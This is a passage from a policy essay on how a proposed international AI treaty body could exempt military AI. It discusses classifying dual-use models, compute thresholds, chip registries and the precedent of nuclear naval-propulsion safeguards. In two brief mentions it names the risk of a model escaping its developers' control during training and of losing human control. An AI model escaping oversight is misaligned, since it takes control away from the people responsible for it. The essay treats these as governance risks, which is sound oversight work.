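This analysis gives the IAIO a reason to exempt military AI, because it helps explain why states would resist inspections of their military systems. A treaty limited to civilian AI avoids those inspections, but somebody must still decide whether a project is civilian or military, and a blurred line makes that decision harder. The cryptographic checks that Harack and colleagues propose could help, but they are not ready for use.

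Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, also argues that separating military from civilian uses is far harder for AI than for physical items such as nuclear weapons. Vaynman and Volpe, however, think peaceful and military nuclear programmes are also hard to tell apart, and that nuclear inspections work because the technology is confined to a few uses. If they are right, better methods for identifying military AI would solve only part of the problem.

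A developer's intentions do not reliably predict how its products will be used. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, publicly opposes combat use of its products. Yet Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) report in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* that fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine and elsewhere. Companies also change their policies. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare" from its usage rules, as Csernatoni describes. Under a treaty that accepted a company's terms of use as proof of civilian purpose, this change would have immediately reclassified OpenAI's models.

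### Keeping the technologies apart

Some critics think the law should separate the technologies themselves. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap*, a paper from the AI Now Institute and the messaging service Signal, that policymakers have focused on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and have neglected uses that armies are already adopting. These uses are intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, together known as ISTAR.

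Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the personal information used to train commercial models, some of it scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, can also help an army track people and draw up target lists. Contractors adapt these models with military data. An adversary can do the same because the models are commercially available, and it may be able to extract training data by querying a model, without having its weights. Dependence on commercial models also gives attackers new ways into military systems. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial models.

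Khlaaf and colleagues also criticise thresholds based on training compute. A narrow model built for one military task can outperform a general one at that task and stay far below the threshold, so a treaty aimed at the largest models would miss it. Israel's use of the Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza supports the point that dangerous targeting tools needn't be frontier models. They blame the two systems for contributing to many civilian deaths, and acknowledge that neither is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind products such as ChatGPT. That limits what the example can prove about commercial models, for which their evidence is largely proposals and contractors' advertising. Their broader claim that compute is a false measure of capability goes too far. Compute is an imperfect measure, but the largest training runs have generally produced the most capable general-purpose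 models.

Insulating military AI from commercial models would make the treaty's line much easier to apply, because each model would be military or civilian from the start. But armies would have to give up the most advanced commercial models or pay for separate ones, and under Khlaaf and colleagues' proposal, developers would also have to remove personal data from commercial training sets. Frontier developers' recent contracts with defence firms are instead bringing commercial and military AI closer together.

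Shared infrastructure can be as hard to classify as a shared model. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, an ICT4Peace Foundation paper, Stauffacher (2026) reports that attackers struck large commercial data centres in the Gulf during hostilities in June 2026, on the stated grounds that the centres' computing capacity supported one side's military operations. The outages spread through banking, payments, transport and logistics in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

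States certified by the IAIO might have to license data centres as well as models. Their regulators would then have to decide how to treat a data centre that does both military and civilian work. Under the EU's rule for mixed purposes, the whole facility would need to meet civilian standards, but its military work would stay exempt. That seems sensible for a regulator, since civilian users such as banks depend on the same building. However, a civilian licence would not settle whether the building was a lawful target under the law of war.

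### Regulating uses and extreme risks

A defender of the civilian limit can reply that the law often regulates uses without sorting the technologies themselves into civilian and military. The same airliner can carry tourists one week and troops the next, and the Chicago Convention has worked despite this for decades. In its 2026 dispute with the US government, Anthropic similarly objected to particular uses, not to government customers in general.

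National AI prohibitions mostly target uses rather than capabilities. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one, and found that prohibitions address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. This shows that lawmakers find use-based rules practical to write, but not that the rules work. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the study are in binding law. Schwab and colleagues also point out that authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it.

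Other countries can verify how an aircraft is used more easily than how an AI model is used. They can follow an aircraft on radar and check its flight plan, but they can't see what a ministry does with a model on a classified network. Use-based rules therefore suit harms that a regulator can observe and reverse, such as an unlawful loan decision. They are much less suitable for a model that could escape its developers' control during training, before anyone has used it.

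For such cases, Stauffacher proposes a line based on risk and capability, regardless of whether the builder is civilian or military. Binding international rules would cover only loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to models trained with about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Voluntary cooperation or national law would cover everything else. The proposal follows the example of banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system and continued to regulate other banks themselves.

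Stauffacher's principle is that safety rules should follow "what systems can do, not who built them". Applied consistently, it would cover a defence ministry's model as well as a company's, so neither the state laboratory nor the contractor in the table would be exempt because of its customer. It would not cover most military AI, including the small targeting models that worry Khlaaf and colleagues. Armed forces might therefore accept it more readily than a general treaty on military AI, though they would still have to let someone verify their largest training runs.

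Stauffacher wants the UN's Scientific Panel to review the threshold and the Global Dialogue to host the negotiations, but the resolution that created both bodies limits them to the non-military domain. States would have to change that mandate or negotiate elsewhere before the rules could cover military misuse. Stauffacher also concedes that the proposal assumes AI infrastructure will remain civilian, identifiable and stable. The strikes in the Gulf cast doubt on whether it will remain civilian, and capable models that run on small local devices weaken the assumption that it will remain identifiable and stable.

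## Keeping the exemption from weakening the civilian rules

If military AI needs no licence, a government has a reason to call a project military. The exemption can also weaken the civilian rules even if every project is labelled honestly, because models and chips move between civilian and military users. Drafters can reduce these risks, but most remedies require states to disclose something about their military AI.

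### How the exemption can fail

If a company's next model seemed likely to fail its risk assessment, the government could place the project under its defence ministry, and the IAIO's definition would then exempt it. The change would show in the licensing records, because the company would stop applying for licences while it kept buying chips. This pattern would justify questions but would not prove a violation, since companies also take on genuine defence work.

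An exempt data centre could also train a model that later reaches the market. The army may have had a real need for the model, and a contractor may build a commercial product on it years later. That product would rely on a powerful model for which nobody holds a licence, but buyers and customs officers would notice this only if sellers had to name the licence.

A military model could be stolen even if the state that built it follows the rules. Trager and colleagues write that determined states can steal AI systems, and that running an advanced model takes much less computing power than creating it. Many more groups could therefore use a stolen military model than could build one. Civilian developers would have to demonstrate their security to get a licence, but the treaty would leave the security of exempt projects to the armed forces. Armies have their own reasons to guard a valuable model,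 but if their security failed, the theft might go unnoticed for a long time because copying a file leaves the original in place. The first sign might be an unlicensed operator offering a capability that no licensed model has.

Rival governments may also relax their civilian rules because they suspect each other of hidden military work. Their regulators might grant more waivers, approve licences without a proper review or stop penalising firms. The IAIO could detect some of this if it judged results as well as laws. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, which assesses countries against 11 defined outcomes. But an audit of the civilian regulator could not settle suspicions about military work, because the auditors would have no access to the military sites.

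### The gap in the import rule

The IAIO's main penalty is the loss of trade, so its enforcement depends largely on what the trade rules cover. In their summary of the regime, Trager and colleagues ask states to require that any AI involved in developing a product be "trained in an IAIO-certified jurisdiction". This condition concerns only where the AI was trained, and certification shows only that the state regulates civilian AI properly. A military model trained in a certified state meets the condition even though no civilian regulator has examined it. Read literally, the rule would let a company build a product on that model and export it to every other certified state without an inspection.

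The proposed licence for frontier models covers deployment as well as development, so it could be read as letting a regulator demand a licence when somebody releases the military model to the public. However, the IAIO's definition would keep the model exempt even then. The authors may have assumed that anything on sale would count as civilian. They were sketching an institution, and a treaty would need more exact wording.

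The export rule has a similar weakness, because the proposal does not reserve the chips sold to certified states for civilian buyers. A certificate for good civilian regulation could therefore help a state's army obtain chips. Exporting governments could still refuse, since Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for such exports but not sufficient.

A drafter could close the import gap by tying market access to the model's licence. The seller would name the licence for each frontier model used in the product, and a model from an exempt project would need a licence before anybody could sell it. This would require a record that follows the model through the supply chain. Trager and colleagues describe a system of this kind in forestry, where certified wood passes only between certified businesses because nobody can identify sustainably harvested wood by looking at it. They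 note that techniques also exist for marking digital files and showing that nobody has tampered with them.

Marking would not catch every case, because a company could use an exempt model to write training data for a new model that contains none of the original files. The licence application would have to cover this. Developers would already have to describe their training data, so the regulator could also ask which models produced it.

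### What an exempt data centre could train

The thresholds that Trager and colleagues suggest, 10²⁴ FLOP for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre, allow a rough estimate of how much an exemption could hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a data centre with 1,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁷ per second and reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. A data centre with 20,000 chips takes about 35 hours.

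An exempt site barely large enough to need a civilian licence could therefore train about one model a month that would need a licence if a company built it. But 10²⁴ FLOP is no longer near the frontier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists higher thresholds in domestic rules: 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Stauffacher's 2026 proposal, meant to catch only the most advanced systems, starts at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If that range is a fair guide, frontier training in 2026 uses roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the IAIO's example, though this is inferred from a proposed threshold and not measured from actual training runs.

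The table shows how long exempt sites of different sizes would need, assuming that every chip works on one training run without interruption.

| Exempt chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 145 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |

A military site with 1,000 chips could not realistically train a frontier model, while a site with 100,000 could train one in a month at the lower figure. A treaty could therefore require states to disclose information only about large military sites, so armies would have much less to disclose. The limit would have to apply to a state's total exempt capacity. Trager and colleagues warn that developers could split a training run between several sites that are each below the threshold, and they suggest considering the distance between sites and the speed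 of their connections.

Faster chips would shorten the times, and better algorithms would produce the same capabilities with less computation. The calculation also does not apply to small targeting models.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear law has a military exemption with conditions attached. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not ban every military use, however, and a submarine reactor is not a weapon. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, therefore lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military activity. Paragraph 14 sets these conditions:

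- The state tells the IAEA about the activity and makes clear that it breaks no earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes.
- The state also makes clear that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives while safeguards are off.
- Safeguards stop only while the material is in the military activity, and they apply again as soon as it returns to peaceful use. The arrangement identifies the period or circumstances as far as possible.
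- The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
- The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but only to matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

Australia and Brazil were still working out how to apply such terms in 2026. Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its security partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. In June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, told the IAEA's board in *Agenda item 11* (2026) that talks on an arrangement were continuing, including on the boundaries of the area within which inspectors would account for the material. Meanwhile, the IAEA had visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples. Once the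 two sides finish the arrangement, the IAEA's director general will send it to the board "for appropriate action".

Article 13 of Brazil's safeguards agreement is its version of the clause. Brazil announced its decision to open talks in December 2021, according to the IAEA (2024). In November 2025, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna said that Brazil and the IAEA had accelerated their technical discussions and that the agency was regularly verifying design information. In June 2026, the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted that consultations with states planning naval nuclear propulsion had continued. The Australian mission's list of statements, *IAEA Board of Governors 2026*, shows that the board discussed the Australian and Brazilian programmes again on 18 November.

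South Korea has joined them. In February 2026, the nuclear policy analyst Rauf (2026) saw no evidence that South Korea had officially told the IAEA about its submarine plans, and argued that it was legally required to. By September, South Korea had formally notified the agency that it wanted to begin consultations (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). An AI treaty could avoid a similar argument by stating exactly when a government has to declare an exempt project.

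The clause remains controversial. Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, writes of loopholes in the treaty and its safeguards agreements. The AUKUS partners reply, in a statement published by the Australian Permanent Mission, that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that Australia's arrangement will let the IAEA keep meeting its technical objectives throughout the submarines' lives. Both can be right, because drafters may foresee a use and still leave its terms too vague. Some opponents of AUKUS want a group of experts to help design a model arrangement for all states. Mayhew, in *Naval nuclear propulsion and IAEA safeguards*, is sceptical, noting that an arrangement for Australia might look little like one for a country in different circumstances. An AI treaty that set common minimum terms and left room for additions would at least keep each government from negotiating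 its exemption from scratch.

Paragraph 14 is a better template for chips than for AI models. Nuclear inspectors compare the recorded amount of material with the amount they find, and they can do the same with chips. A stolen or secretly transferred model leaves no shortage to detect. The nuclear exemption also keeps one prohibition in force, since the state still may not make a weapon. The IAIO proposal has no prohibition that would still bind an exempt project. A drafter could add one by barring any commercial use without a licence.

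The politics of an AI treaty would also differ. Trager and colleagues point out that IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. The most heavily armed states did not have to accept the conditions that now apply to Australia and Brazil. An AI treaty would need the leading military powers to accept similar conditions.

### Protective clauses and their costs

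The simplest safeguard is to require each state to declare its military data centres above a certain size and the date on which each became exempt. Relabelling a company's data centre as military would then require a declaration, which would create a record. However, a list of sites could help an enemy choose targets. The state could instead give the addresses to its national regulator and tell the IAIO only the number of sites and their combined capacity. Other governments would then have to trust that regulator, which a rival may not do.

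A chip registry would help to check the declarations. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO could track the location and ownership of hardware for civilian AI. In a separate note, they say that tracking all specialised AI hardware would strengthen the regime, and recommend exploring a registry with a unique identity number for each chip. A registry limited to civilian hardware would stop tracking a chip as soon as a defence ministry bought it. If the registry also included military owners, the IAIO could compare the chips that manufacturers had sold with those that states had declared, and ask states about any difference.

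The registry would also limit how much training a state could hide. At the rate assumed above, 20,000 chips can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so a state that declared that many could not have trained a 10²⁷ FLOP model on them in that time. The IAIO could work this out without knowing what the chips were doing. The totals would still reveal something about military strength, and an army behind its rivals might be especially reluctant to publish them. Smuggled chips and chips bought before the registry began would weaken the limit, so states would have to start with an inventory of existing hardware.

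Inspecting a military model when it returns to civilian use would address the risk to the public more directly. The inspection has to happen before release, while the state still controls the model. If a state considers design information especially sensitive, the IAEA's model agreement lets inspectors examine it on the state's premises, so the state does not have to send it to the agency. A civilian regulator could likewise limit the exposure of secrets by testing a military model inside a military building, using staff with security clearance. An army that did not want even this could keep the model out of civilian use.

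But testing a finished model may not be enough. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science and quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. The regulator would also want to know how the developers trained the model. Exempt projects could keep sealed training records, possibly with the cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues describe, and open them only if somebody applied to release the model. This would mean extra work for many projects that never leave the military, and some records would contain classified data that even a cleared civilian regulator could not see.

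A review date is easy to write into the treaty but can make it harder to negotiate, because an army may oppose a text that could later cover it. The compute thresholds and the exemption also need different timetables. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to review compute thresholds at least once a year or even every couple of months. The exemption could be reviewed after about five years, which is how long Harack and colleagues thought serious work on verifying data centres would take. That review would be more useful if states had declared their exempt capacity in the meantime, because they would have evidence of whether it had grown faster than the licensed sector.

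States' fear of exposing secrets is reasonable. Trager and colleagues say that states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets, and they expect countries at the frontier to withhold some information from the IAIO. The IAEA's experience with intelligence reports suggests that confidentiality rules may help. After secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq following the Gulf War, the agency began to consider material from national intelligence services. It limited access to a few staff, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished breaches. Trager and colleagues cite research arguing that these protections led states to share more. But those states were mostly sharing information about other countries, which is easier than disclosing their own military programmes.

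The clauses therefore differ in how much they require states to reveal. A licence before release exposes only models that a state has chosen to put on the market, so it is the easiest to defend and belongs in even a modest treaty. A registry of national totals reveals more, but inspectors would not have to enter military sites. If the IAIO already had reliable totals, a public list of facilities would probably not be worth the support the treaty would lose.

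### Whether civilian methods will carry over

Trager and colleagues hope that civilian regulation will also make military AI safer. They expect armed forces to depend on civilian technology and supply chains, military systems to follow civilian standards de facto, and experience with technical monitoring to help with later military agreements.

The supply-chain argument has the best support, since armed forces already buy commercial models, which would have passed civilian checks. But the checks would cover the model as sold, not any changes a defence ministry made afterwards. Testing whether a chatbot helps criminals also gives little information about how well it identifies targets. And a government may drop a supplier whose conditions it dislikes, as the US government did when it broke with Anthropic, although that dispute was about permitted uses, not safety testing.

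Aviation gives less reason to expect civilian standards to become binding on armed forces. More than 80 years after governments agreed to the Chicago Convention, an air force can still choose whether to follow the convention's safety rules. The same could easily happen with AI, because a ministry that adopts the IAIO's standards voluntarily can drop them when it is in a hurry.

For monitoring, the Australian submarines are the more hopeful case. The IAEA has visited locations connected with a military project and taken environmental samples there, as it does when checking peaceful programmes. The AUKUS partners say the agency will be able to confirm that nobody has diverted declared material. However, the inspectors would check the material, not how the navy uses it, and the arrangement is still unfinished more than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force.

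The same division seems likely for AI. A method that verified training in a commercial data centre could work in a military one, but it would reveal much less about a model inside a drone or a missile.

The IAIO's design may limit what it learns. National regulators would inspect the companies, so they would gain the technical experience, while the IAIO's staff would become experts in auditing regulators. The IAIO's monitoring service for smaller states would give its staff some practice, but probably not with the most advanced models. A future military agreement between rivals would need verification methods that both sides had tested and trusted. The leading states could start testing them under a civilian treaty by letting the IAIO try out equipment in a few of their commercial data centres.
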